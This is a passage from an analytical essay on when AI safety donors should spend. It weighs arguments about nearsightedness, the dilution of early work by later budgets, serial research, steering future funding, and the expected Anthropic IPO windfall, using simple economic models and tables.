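The claim about timing rests mainly on nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing in advance which work will prove useful. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the largest risk, that she had worked on a minor part of the problem, that regulating AI research mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done when he wrote had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Nearsightedness reduces the value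 of money, political influence and committed supporters less, because people can redirect them once the problem becomes clearer.

Ord wrote this in 2014, when he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He based that on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. If a tenfold penalty builds up steadily over 25 to 35 years, each year of delay makes work 7 to 10% more valuable, and five years make it only 1.4 to 1.6 times as valuable. A donor who expects the danger within five years should therefore not apply Ord's tenfold penalty.

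The penalty may not build up steadily, though. Researchers probably learn more from new AI systems than from the passage of time, and they could learn as much in five years of fast progress as in the previous twenty-five. A 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, apparently by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, supports a steep penalty. It was posted under Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), which argues against making AI more capable in order to help safety research. The commenter thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. He also thought it fairly likely that he would one day conclude that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

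These figures are two people's impressions, not measurements. The comment also concedes that the average penalty is below ten, presumably because a few early projects turn out to be very valuable. A donor who could recognise those projects would have much less reason to wait than one who chooses at random.

Nearsightedness makes dilution worse because Cotton-Barratt's total weights each unit of work by its relevance. If a field spends $1 billion early and $1 billion late, and an early dollar is a tenth as useful as a late one, the total is $1.1 billion in late dollars. If late spending rises to $10 billion, the total becomes $10.1 billion, and an early dollar loses about 90% of its value. If all dollars counted equally, the total would rise from $2 billion to $11 billion, and an early dollar would lose about 80% of its value.

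Dividing the value of present work by ten for nearsightedness and by ten again for a tenfold larger total overstates the loss, because it counts the same loss twice. Ord's tenth already includes the chance that other people would have done the work anyway, and they would pay for it out of the same later budgets that make the expected total so large.

The timing claim also rests on the assumption that later researchers will see the problem clearly. Some of their better understanding will come from better AI systems, which will arrive whatever donors do, but the rest will come from earlier research, including research that failed. Ord accepted that some early research would be necessary to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter, and someone replying to his essay in 2014 argued that people learn things from concrete research that they cannot learn from abstract theorising.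 If everyone waited for a clearer understanding of the problem, it would take longer to arrive. This justifies some early research, but probably much less than researchers would do if they expected the research itself to solve the problem.

### If the growth may not come

The 1/total rule uses a total that nobody knows yet. Cotton-Barratt notes that one should average 1/total across the possible totals rather than average the totals first, which gives the wrong answer.

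Suppose a problem has an even chance of receiving $10 billion or $200 billion in total, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that total. A donor who uses the average total of $105 billion will value a dollar at 1/105, or about 0.0095. The correct value is the average of 1/10 and 1/200, which is 0.0525, or about 5.5 times as much. A dollar would have the same value if the total were certain to be about $19 billion. About 95% of the expected good from a dollar comes from the $10 billion case, because a dollar does twenty times as much good there.

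The case without growth matters a great deal even when it is unlikely.

| Chance that the total is $10bn instead of $200bn | Average total | Certain total at which a dollar would be worth the same | Share of a dollar's expected value that comes from the $10bn case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $105bn | $19bn | 95% |
| 25% | $153bn | $35bn | 87% |
| 10% | $181bn | $69bn | 69% |
| 5% | $191bn | $103bn | 51% |

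If returns to funding are logarithmic, the expected value of a dollar spent now is at least its value without growth multiplied by the chance that growth fails. A donor who sees a 10% chance of failure can therefore discount her work by at most 90%, however large the budgets might become. This considerably weakens the view, because forecasts in this field have been wrong by large factors in both directions. A practical rule that follows is to choose work that would be useful even if the money never came.

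She should first ask why the money might not come. If investors lose confidence in AI and company budgets collapse, AI progress will probably slow too, and the danger will come later or not at all. Present work would then be worth less than the table implies. But total funding can also be small because dangerous systems arrive before the large budgets do, and then the problem is as serious as ever. Suppose the $10 billion and $200 billion cases are equally likely. Even if the danger were only a fifth as likely in the $10 billion case, that case would still account for 80% of the expected value of present work.

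Expected funding for AI safety has failed to arrive before. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a large source of donations to the field. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, an essay on funding in effective altruism (a movement to which many AI safety donors belong), reported that donors had less money than in the past while opportunities in AI safety had grown dramatically. It concluded that marginal grants seemed more valuable than before. A donor who in early 2022 thought her own giving was less valuable because she expected money from FTX had underestimated its value.

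Later events weaken this example. Foundations now expect to commit about $1.85 billion in 2026. For a problem that needs to be solved once, some years from now, a few years of low funding make little difference to total funding. The collapse mattered much more for work that must be done every year, and for groups that could not survive until the money returned.

### Research that late money cannot buy

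The dilution argument depends on dollars spent in 2026 and 2030 being interchangeable parts of one total, and they aren't if research has to happen in sequence. Ord called this "serial depth" and compared it to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next.

If a line of research has five stages, each of which takes at least two years and needs the results of the stage before, then a budget that arrives four years before the deadline can pay for at most two stages, however large it is. The research will finish in time only if someone has already completed the first three. The expected total of funding is then a poor guide to the value of early work, because most of that money would go to research that comes too late to matter. Completing the early stages makes the later money useful, so early work becomes more valuable as the later budget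 grows.

Timing matters even if research isn't strictly sequential, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the same ideas. If a year's useful output rises with the square root of that year's spending, a dollar spent when the field has $100 million a year achieves ten times as much as a dollar spent when it has $10 billion. That would exactly cancel a tenfold penalty for nearsightedness. The square root is only an assumption, but it seems very likely that doing everything at once makes each dollar less effective.

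It is unclear how much serial depth AI safety research has. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other on his list. The examples he knew from business suggested that an early start matters over a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh this against the risk of working on the wrong problem. At the time, he expected the danger in 25 to 35 years, so a couple of years gave little reason to begin, but that is a large part of the time left for someone who expects the danger in four or five years.

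Researchers have openly disagreed about whether adding people can speed up alignment research. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment research is serial, while many people can work in parallel on making AI more capable. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects this and says Soares gave no real evidence for it. But the commenter accepts that researchers get in one another's way when they crowd into fewer topics, so the disagreement is partly about how much time a larger budget can save.

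How much an early start helps is hard to settle because researchers can rarely list the stages of a solution in advance. Someone who starts early on the wrong sequence gains little, so nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what work will be needed, also reduces the value of a head start. The argument from serial depth, that some work has to be done in successive stages, is most convincing when the time a project needs is obvious beforehand. For example, a record of how deployed AI systems behave over five years takes five years to collect. If nobody starts one in 2026, a government that wants it in 2031 cannot buy it in 2030.

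## The view that present work gains value by directing later money

A donor who expects later budgets to be thousands of times larger than her gift may still be able to influence how that money is spent. If her $1 million makes a later $10 billion even slightly more useful, growth looks like a reason to act now. This view is fully consistent with the dilution argument, which concerns only direct work.

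### Why steering may do more good early

Ord made the general argument in 2014 that if a large effort is heading the wrong way, correcting it early does more good than correcting it late, because more of the effort is still to come. He imagined a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should train people who could work on any risk, so more people get the wrong training each year until someone notices.

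He argued similarly for self-improvement, by which he meant any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. The earlier in her career a researcher learns to manage her time, the longer she benefits. An organisation that lowers its own risk of collapse protects all its later work.

Ord's simplest example of growth is money invested at a few percent a year, which would pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can bring a higher return while interested people are easy to find. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

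He found it plausible that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value, though he didn't say exactly what he was comparing it with. If he meant later research, and if early research is worth less than a tenth as much as later research, as he also thought plausible, then an hour of such labour in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. These are one philosopher's guesses, and no model or data supports them.

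They also depend on a long period of growth. If one hour becomes a hundred over 25 to 35 years, which is when Ord expected most of the danger from AI, the growth rate is 14 to 20% a year. At those rates, one hour becomes only 1.9 to 2.5 hours after five years. The growth rates are at least realistic, since the research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year.

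The value of course setting depends on how much money is still to be spent when the correction takes effect, so it does not need decades of compounding. Most of the money may come late. In the earlier scenario, where company research spending doubles every year and safety keeps a constant share, a correction that took effect at the start of 2029 would still affect more than three quarters of what companies spend on safety from 2026 to 2030. The reason to begin in 2026 would be that large organisations take years to change direction.

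Work to steer later funding is useless if it takes years and dangerous AI arrives first. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord puts the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect and that there is a one in five chance such AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. In the thread *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026), Ord wrote that his community had gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it, and was neglecting work that is useful only if AI comes later.

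A commenter on *Broad timelines* disagrees, giving a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. At those odds, the book keeps half its value. Since 50% and 80% differ by less than a factor of two, this disagreement matters less than it may appear to. The commenter also argues, though this is harder to quantify, that work aimed at early AI tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if it comes early.

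### How present work could direct later money

A ministry that suddenly has £100 million for AI safety needs projects to spend it on. If researchers have already defined a problem, published first results and shown how to measure progress, an official can fund more of that work. A research agenda can also spread to companies. *The case for independent AI safety funding* claims that industry labs have adopted some methods that nonprofits and academics explored first, though it is an appeal to donors and may overstate this.

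Large budgets also need people to manage them. A programme that trains 50 researchers today will supply some of the staff who choose projects in 2030, and those staff will tend to fund work they understand. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Many governments now want to hire people who work in it.

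A test or technical standard can direct far more money than it costs to write. If regulators require companies to pass a test, every company will spend money on passing it, including those with no interest in the research behind it. However, they will spend just as much on passing a bad test. The independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will need a test or standard to audit against.

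An institution set up now can receive money later. In October 2026 the British government could promise AISI another £120 million because AISI already existed and had staff. A law can require spending even after the politicians who passed it have left office. *We Need Unhobbled Donors* argues that the chances to influence such decisions pass quickly, because the politics of AI in 2026 will define what American candidates campaign on in 2028.

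People can sometimes direct other people's money without creating a new field or passing a law. For example, Coefficient Giving draws up lists of recommended grants for new donors, which direct those donors' money as soon as they accept the advice.

Most of these routes depend on direct work. Someone who replied to Ord's essay in 2014 argued that a movement needs something to form around. They said that interesting research is better than talk about research at attracting people who want to do research, because talk attracts people who like to talk. Tomasik's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* quotes a comment by Ord suggesting that an organisation recruits much better if it spends a large part of its time, perhaps half, on direct work.

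### A model in which work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt's first model, which favoured work on early AI, assumed that extra work leaves everyone else's work unchanged. His second model assumes instead that work already done leads to more work, so the total done on each problem grows exponentially until people need the solution. If someone raises today's total by 1%, the total at every later date is also 1% higher.

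With logarithmic returns, the date of the deadline then stops mattering. Raising the final total from x to 1.01x adds b × ln(1.01), or about 0.01b, to the chance of success, whatever x is. A 1% boost is worth as much for a problem that people will face in 50 years as for one they will face in 10, if they are equally likely to face both. The remaining question is how large a boost one unit of work provides, and that depends on h, the work done on the problem so far. This gives

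v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where S is again the problem of early AI and L the problem of late AI. The median estimate of the probability ratio was 0.22. The median estimate of h(L)/h(S) was 3, meaning that people had done three times as much work on late AI, so one more unit was a three times larger boost to work on early AI. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

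The ranking reverses because later resources no longer dilute present work. In the first model, work on early AI gains a factor of 10 because it competes with fewer resources and a factor of 1.5 because early AI is easier to foresee, or 15 altogether. In the second model it gains only a factor of 3, which isn't enough to make up for early AI being less likely.

The five estimates of h(L)/h(S) were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. With the probability ratio at its median, a value above about 4.5 puts early AI ahead again, so two of the five estimates would have reversed the result. Cotton-Barratt said the second model's assumptions were probably unrealistic. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. His more cautious conclusion was that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more work.

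The second model also implies how large the effect could be. Suppose a field has done $1 billion of work so far and will have done $10 billion by the deadline. If later spending rises in proportion to the work already done, $1 million spent today adds $10 million to the final total. That matches Ord's guess of a tenfold gain, but it assumes that earlier work causes all of the growth. If later spending responds less strongly to earlier work, the gain is much smaller.

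| Rise in later spending if today's total is 1% higher | What $1 million today adds to the final total |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $1.9 million |
| 0.5% | $5.5 million |
| 1% | $10 million |

### Growth that levels off

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and this can make a head start much less valuable. In Tomasik's example, a quantity starts at 1, roughly doubles for a few periods, and then levels off at 50. Starting one step ahead doubles the value in the first period but raises the sum over all 23 periods by only 5.5%, from 884 to 933, because the quantity would have reached 50 anyway.

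A head start can matter much more when there is a deadline. If only the first five periods count, starting one step ahead raises the sum from 28 to 51, an increase of 82%. Tomasik similarly argues that a year's head start matters a lot if growth is still steep when human-level AI arrives, but little if growth has already levelled off. AI safety budgets are still far from levelling off.

In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) estimated the value of bringing a movement's growth forward. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. That adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to join, or about 25 years of work per recruit. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each recruit adds only about 2.5 years. Recruiting is therefore worth more early on and in movements that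 still have a lot of growth ahead. In this example, a year of work is worth the same however many people are already working. In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he should have allowed for diminishing returns and for the effort of coordinating a large movement.

In January 2026 Tremlett drew Effective Altruism Forum readers back to Ord's essay and asked whether, over the past decade, their community should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. One reply leaned towards yes, arguing that the community still lacks the talent and power needed to solve big problems. This is an argument about thresholds. If a problem can be solved only by an effort above some minimum size, growth that takes a field past that minimum is worth far more than the logarithmic formula implies. The reply gave no evidence that AI safety has such a threshold.

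### How much steering has to achieve

Suppose a problem will receive $10 billion, and a donor spends $1 million trying to direct that money better. If she makes the $10 billion 0.01% more effective, she adds the equivalent of $1 million of later direct work, so she breaks even.

required improvement = cost of steering / later budget = $1 million / $10 billion = 0.01%

This is an average over all possible outcomes, including the likely one in which nobody listens. She would break even with a 1% chance of making the budget 1% more effective, or a 0.1% chance of making it 10% more effective. Moving $2 million from projects half as good as the average to average ones would also be enough. She can take credit only for changes that would not have happened without her. If someone else would have made the same correction a year later, her contribution is one year of better spending.

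The larger the budget, the smaller the improvement needed to break even. $1 million spent now would have to make CAISI's one-year budget of $10 million 10% more effective. The required improvement falls to 0.1% for the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and to 0.008% for the $12.4 billion that companies would spend over five years in the scenario above. Companies aren't necessarily the best target, though, because an outsider usually has much less chance of changing a company's budget than a small public body's.

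The calculation compares steering with direct work done later, so a donor who could fund direct work today needs to adjust it. If a dollar of research today is worth five later dollars, as in the invented example at the start, steering has to make the $10 billion budget 0.05% more effective to match it. If a dollar of research today is worth only a tenth of a later dollar, a 0.001% improvement is enough.

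### Whether a larger budget makes steering more valuable

If returns are logarithmic, steering does not become ten times as valuable when the later budget grows tenfold, even though the same percentage improvement applies to ten times as much money. Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt gives the following derivation, but it uses the same formula as Cotton-Barratt's models.

If steering makes an expected total of x more effective by a fraction s, the chance of success rises from a + b × ln(x) to a + b × ln(x(1 + s)). The gain is b × ln(1 + s), or roughly b × s when s is small, so it does not depend on x. If each doubling of the total adds 5 percentage points, a 1% improvement adds about 0.07 points whether the total is $1 billion or $100 billion. The improvement is equivalent to adding a hundred times as much money in the larger case, but each added dollar raises the chance of success by a hundredth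 as much.

Under the 1/total rule, direct work loses value as total funding grows. Growth therefore makes steering later money more valuable relative to direct work, but not more valuable than it was before. A donor choosing between a research team and a policy group should lean further towards the policy group, but growth gives donors no new reason to prefer AI safety to malaria.

Directing later money becomes more valuable in absolute terms only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in the expected total, with each value set at 100 before the increase.

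| How marginal value falls as the total x grows | Value of an extra dollar of direct work | Value of the same percentage improvement |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't fall | 100 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to 1/√x | 32 | 316 |
| In proportion to 1/x (logarithmic returns) | 10 | 100 |
| In proportion to 1/x² | 1 | 10 |

In every row, the value of steering rises tenfold relative to direct work, but in the last row both lose value. The earlier invented example, in which growth raised the policy group's value from 2 to 8, therefore holds only if returns diminish slowly or a larger budget gives the group more to improve for some other reason.

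One reason growth may make steering money more valuable is that some problems may not share in the growth. Suppose one safety problem will receive $10 billion and an equally important one $100 million, and each doubling of funding adds 5 percentage points to the chance of solving either. Moving 1% of the larger budget to the other problem lowers the chance of solving the first by 0.07 points and raises the chance of solving the second by 5. If the larger budget were only $1 billion, moving 1% of it would still lower the first chance by 0.07 points but would raise the second by only 0.7. Growth in the larger budget therefore makes steering more valuable, even with logarithmic returns, if funding for the neglected problem stays small.

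### Whether earlier work causes later spending

Much of the expected growth in funding has causes other than earlier safety work. Company safety budgets rise with research budgets, and the British government went from a funding freeze to a large increase after a year of incidents. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* treats safety effort as a response to visible warning signs. If this is mostly right, 1% more work today hardly raises later spending, and the two models give the same result.

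Tomasik doubts claims that early work has exponential influence. If a movement grew by 50% a year from 1975 and the early work caused all of that growth, one person-year of work in 1975 would have been as important as 58 person-years in 1985 and more than 190,000 in 2005. He finds this implausible because most movements would have appeared anyway, perhaps a little smaller or a few years later.

This objection is much stronger against growth than against course setting. An incident can determine how much a government spends without determining what it spends the money on. A minister who wants to respond to a hacking incident will need people who can test AI models, and who is available depends on who learned to do it beforehand. But incidents also influence what governments fund. The British package includes money for cyber defences and for a unit that investigates rogue agents, which is roughly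 what one would expect after a year of AI systems breaking into computers. Course setting can have the most influence where the latest incident doesn't already suggest what to buy.

### Influence in a larger field

One person's influence may also shrink as budgets grow. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that many people in the AI safety community currently work at or with the leading AI companies, and that influence is easier to have while the field is uncrowded. The paper predicts that the community's influence will decline if AI takes longer to arrive, especially if governments take control of the leading projects.

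The faster influence falls as budgets grow, the weaker the case for steering later money. In the break-even example, $1 million spent on steering made a $10 billion budget 0.01% more effective. If the budget grows to $100 billion and the same effort makes it only 0.001% more effective, steering is still worth $1 million of direct work. If the percentage effect falls with the square root of the budget, to about 0.003%, steering is worth about $3.2 million. It becomes worth ten times as much as direct work only if the percentage effect stays at 0.01%.

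Someone who expects her influence to shrink could use it before the money arrives, for instance by helping a new institute write its first research plan. This works only if the institute keeps to the plan. A ministry with ten times the money will hire its own experts, and they may start again. Governments can also change an institution's direction quickly, as the US administration did with CAISI in 2026.

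### Steering in the wrong direction

Nearsightedness affects course setting as well as research, because setting a course requires knowing which course is better. Suppose a donor's advice will make a $10 billion budget 1% more effective if she is right and 1% less effective if she is wrong. If she is right 60% of the time, the expected improvement is 0.2%, which is worth $20 million of later direct work. But if she is right only 40% of the time, the expected loss is $20 million, whereas a failed research project usually loses little more than its own budget.

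Efforts to grow a field can also do lasting damage. Ord warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial campaign brings in 300 people at once but permanently puts off 1% of potential supporters. The campaign looks like a success at the movement's present size, since 1% is only 100 people. It brings growth forward by a month, which adds about 81,000 person-years of work. But it also makes the movement 10,000 people smaller once growth levels off, which loses 200,000 person-years over the next 20 years. The loss overtakes the gain only about eight years after growth levels off, so someone who expects the decisive period to end sooner could rationally run the campaign.

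Work that directs money for longer can do more good, but its mistakes also waste more. For example, a bad standard that stays in force for ten years wastes money for ten years. Ord's preference for resources that people can redirect later suggests a way to limit the damage. By the same reasoning, a law that requires independent testing and lets an agency update the tests is safer than a law that names one test. Flexibility also has risks, because the agency may later choose poor tests, and a researcher with general skills may take a job making AI more capable.

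Early research can improve the advice. In the donor's case, research that raised her chance of being right from 60% to 70% would double the expected improvement, from 0.2% to 0.4%. For a $10 billion budget, the research would be worth another $20 million of later direct work, even if it solved no safety problem itself.

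## The view that expected money is a reason to spend sooner

If AI safety funding will be plentiful in two years, a dollar donated before the new money arrives may achieve more than one donated afterwards.

### The money expected from Anthropic's staff

In December 2025 Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, considered giving some of his savings as well. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* says that many Anthropic employees shared the outlook of effective altruism and might soon be able to sell their shares. People were talking of a $300 billion valuation, and the median forecast on the prediction market Manifold was for a stock market listing in June 2027. Kaufman thought the extra donations could run to billions, and that the groups he most wanted to support would then need staff and plans more than money. He wanted to help them prepare. He also regretted not giving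 more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

Commenters doubted that so much money would come. Michael Dickens gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public. Nick Laing observed that few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall, and expected many to find reasons to keep the money. Vasco Grilo calculated that a tenfold rise in effective altruism's funding, then about $900 million a year, would require $9 billion in 2026, or 3% of Anthropic's value once public. Other readers guessed that the staff would give anywhere from $250 million, most of it within a few years, to $7.5 billion over twenty years.

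Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, seven months before the forecasters' median date. At the listing price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where the gifts would come from. The first three estimates below come from the news site TechCrunch and total $156 billion.

| Source of gifts | Estimated value | Share price assumed | Main doubt |
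|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which owns 5% of the company | $80bn | about $95 | No timetable, and a purpose much broader than AI safety |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $23bn | about $95 | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts, up to three shares for each one pledged | $53bn | about $95 | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
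| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | $83 | Voluntary and revocable, with no recipients chosen |

All of these amounts depend on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the founders' pledge a month earlier at the last private price. The shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*, and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. At those prices, TechCrunch's $156 billion would be $121 billion and $199 billion, respectively. The $78 billion difference is about forty times what all the foundations together expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

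Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. It also cites TechCrunch, which interviewed employees and institutions and found that the money will probably go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. About half the staff take part in the share donation programme, but far fewer have formally promised to give. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times count of just over 60 current and former employees who have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to effective altruism.

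If a fifth of the employees' pledges and the matching gifts goes to AI safety over ten years, that would add about $1.5 billion a year, nearly doubling what the foundations expect to commit in 2026. If the share is a twentieth, the addition would be about $380 million a year, or a fifth more. A doubling is much more plausible than a tenfold rise for the whole field, like the one Kaufman imagined for a single charity, because a tenfold rise would use up the entire $76 billion in less than five years.

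The money will also take time to arrive. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell their shares. Some employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors immediate tax relief, let them choose the charities later, and have no annual payout requirement. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have ever managed to "empty the safe".

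### Why a dollar does more in a lean year

Kaufman's argument depends on each extra dollar spent within a year producing less useful work than the one before. Suppose that spending x in a year produces x^0.3 units of useful work, so an extra dollar produces 0.3 × x^(−0.7) units. If spending in a later year is ten times as high, an extra dollar then produces about a fifth as much as it does now (10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.2).

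Kaufman gives the example of a charity whose other income rises from $1 million to $10 million. A donor already giving $100,000 this year does 4.6 times as much good by adding another $100,000 now as by giving it next year. The table shows how many later dollars it takes to match one dollar now, for several rates of diminishing returns.

| Rise in yearly spending | Yearly output x^0.5 | Yearly output x^0.3 | Yearly output x^0.2 | Logarithmic yearly output |
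|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Fivefold | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Tenfold | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 10 |

This advantage disappears if only the total matters, but even a problem that needs solving only once can have diminishing returns to spending within each year, because new staff need training and teams working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If yearly research output is x^0.3, where x is that year's spending in billions of dollars, then spending $10 billion in one year produces about two units of research, while spending $1 billion a year for ten years produces ten. A late rush wastes most of its money even though each unit of research counts equally towards the solution whenever it is done.

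Kaufman told a commenter that he was thinking more about how much projects benefit from smoother funding than about how fast the marginal dollar loses value. A charity that expects ten times its present budget can use money now to hire the managers who will handle the growth. A donor who thinks this way would favour groups that want to expand over groups that will stay the same size.

The argument applies only to work that the new donors will fund. David Manheim commented that Anthropic's listing would probably not help Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, but that people who value interpretability should expect an influx of money. Another commenter noted that much of the pledged equity can go only to registered charities. Political groups may therefore see a smaller rise in funding, which would give their donors less reason to spend sooner.

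Large funders can also remove the advantage of giving early by smoothing their own spending. Grilo argued that they should ideally move money between years until a marginal dollar did as much good in one year as in another. Coefficient Giving has started to do something like this. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it wanted to "spend faster" partly because of the expected money. The foundations' commitments rose about 3.6-fold between 2025 and 2026. Under the x^0.3 curve, and assuming recipients spent commitments in the year they were made, a dollar given when Kaufman wrote did about 2.5 times as much as one given a year later. The faster the foundations spend now, the less advantage remains for an individual who gives before the Anthropic money arrives.

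### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when to give. In the model, one funder controls all of effective altruism's money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) goes well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and influence and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the community's control over how companies and governments develop AGI, through either personal connections or laws.

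With the essay's best guesses filled in, these equations describe how the funder's money M, research R and influence I change each year:

M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence, and r is the growth rate of the funder's capital. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to the community may fall behind others. The term I^0.3 means that having influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c falls as other people compete for influence.

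Research and influence combine into a single quantity, preparedness:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. Cook and Corlouer use ρ = 0.3, so a funder can make up for some missing influence with research, but less and less efficiently. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is

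Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The curve is S-shaped, so the first gains in preparedness barely raise the chance of success, gains near S₀ raise it quickly, and later gains add little. The constant l sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ sets how much preparedness success requires. The funder maximises the average of Q over all possible AGI arrival dates, giving slightly less weight to later dates.

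| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Starting capital for AI risk | $4bn |
| Growth of capital | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% |
| Effect of doubling a year's research spending | 23% more new research |
| Effect of doubling a year's influence spending | 15% more new influence |
| Influence gained from a given sum, compared with 2015 | 90% in 2017, 60% in 2022, eventually 2% |
| Discount for other catastrophes and unknowns | 2% a year |
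| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | 25% if the problem is easy, 10% if medium, 4% if hard |

Cook and Corlouer describe the fall to 2% as influence becoming 50 times more expensive than in 2015, but the fall has a far larger effect in the equation. The factor c multiplies the influence a funder gains, while doubling the spending raises that influence by only 15%. If c halves, the funder must spend 32 times as much in a year to gain the same influence, since 32^0.2 = 2. A funder who waits while c falls cannot realistically make up the loss with investment returns, so in this model funders have a strong reason to buy influence early.

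The next table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The essay's figures for the hard cases vary slightly between passages, so the table gives ranges for them. The number in brackets shows how much the best plan improves on spending 4% every year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
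|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its AI risk money a year at the time, below every rate in the table. The rates are highest when AGI is near, because money left over when AGI arrives has no value in the model. But the gain from good timing is modest. In the hard cases where AGI arrives late, a funder who spends 4% a year does almost as well as one who follows the best plan.

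Cook and Corlouer's model gives some support to Kaufman's reasoning. When they assume that capital will grow more slowly, the best rate of spending falls, so expecting more money is a reason to spend more now. But capital in the model grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. They tried adding a steady inflow from new donors and doubted that it would change the recommendations much. They did not model a single large windfall.

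Each extra dollar also adds less value in the model as the total grows. The average chance of success is 32% with the starting $4 billion, 33% with 10% more, and 67% with ten times as much. On the model's unrounded figures, a dollar added between $6 billion and $40 billion raises that chance on average about a fifth as much as a dollar added to the original $4 billion.

The inputs are mostly guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. For the research exponent of 0.3, he gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6. A month after publication he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times, to find the plan that does best on average. The best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used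 few samples and that the simulation let the funder spend some money at the last minute, which he expected to lower the best early rate. Even so, for a funder who is unsure about all the inputs, 4–6% is probably better advice than any single cell of the table.

### Inputs that are out of date

Cook and Corlouer published their estimate of the community's wealth on 24 October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. Of the $32.3 billion they estimated, $17 billion belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Without his fortune the community had $15.3 billion, and the 15% they assigned to AI risk comes to about $2.3 billion. Excluding his fortune also lowers the growth rate. They estimated that the community had $10 billion in 2015, so its wealth would have grown by 6 or 7% a year to mid-2022 instead of about 20%, and slower growth lowers the best rate of spending.

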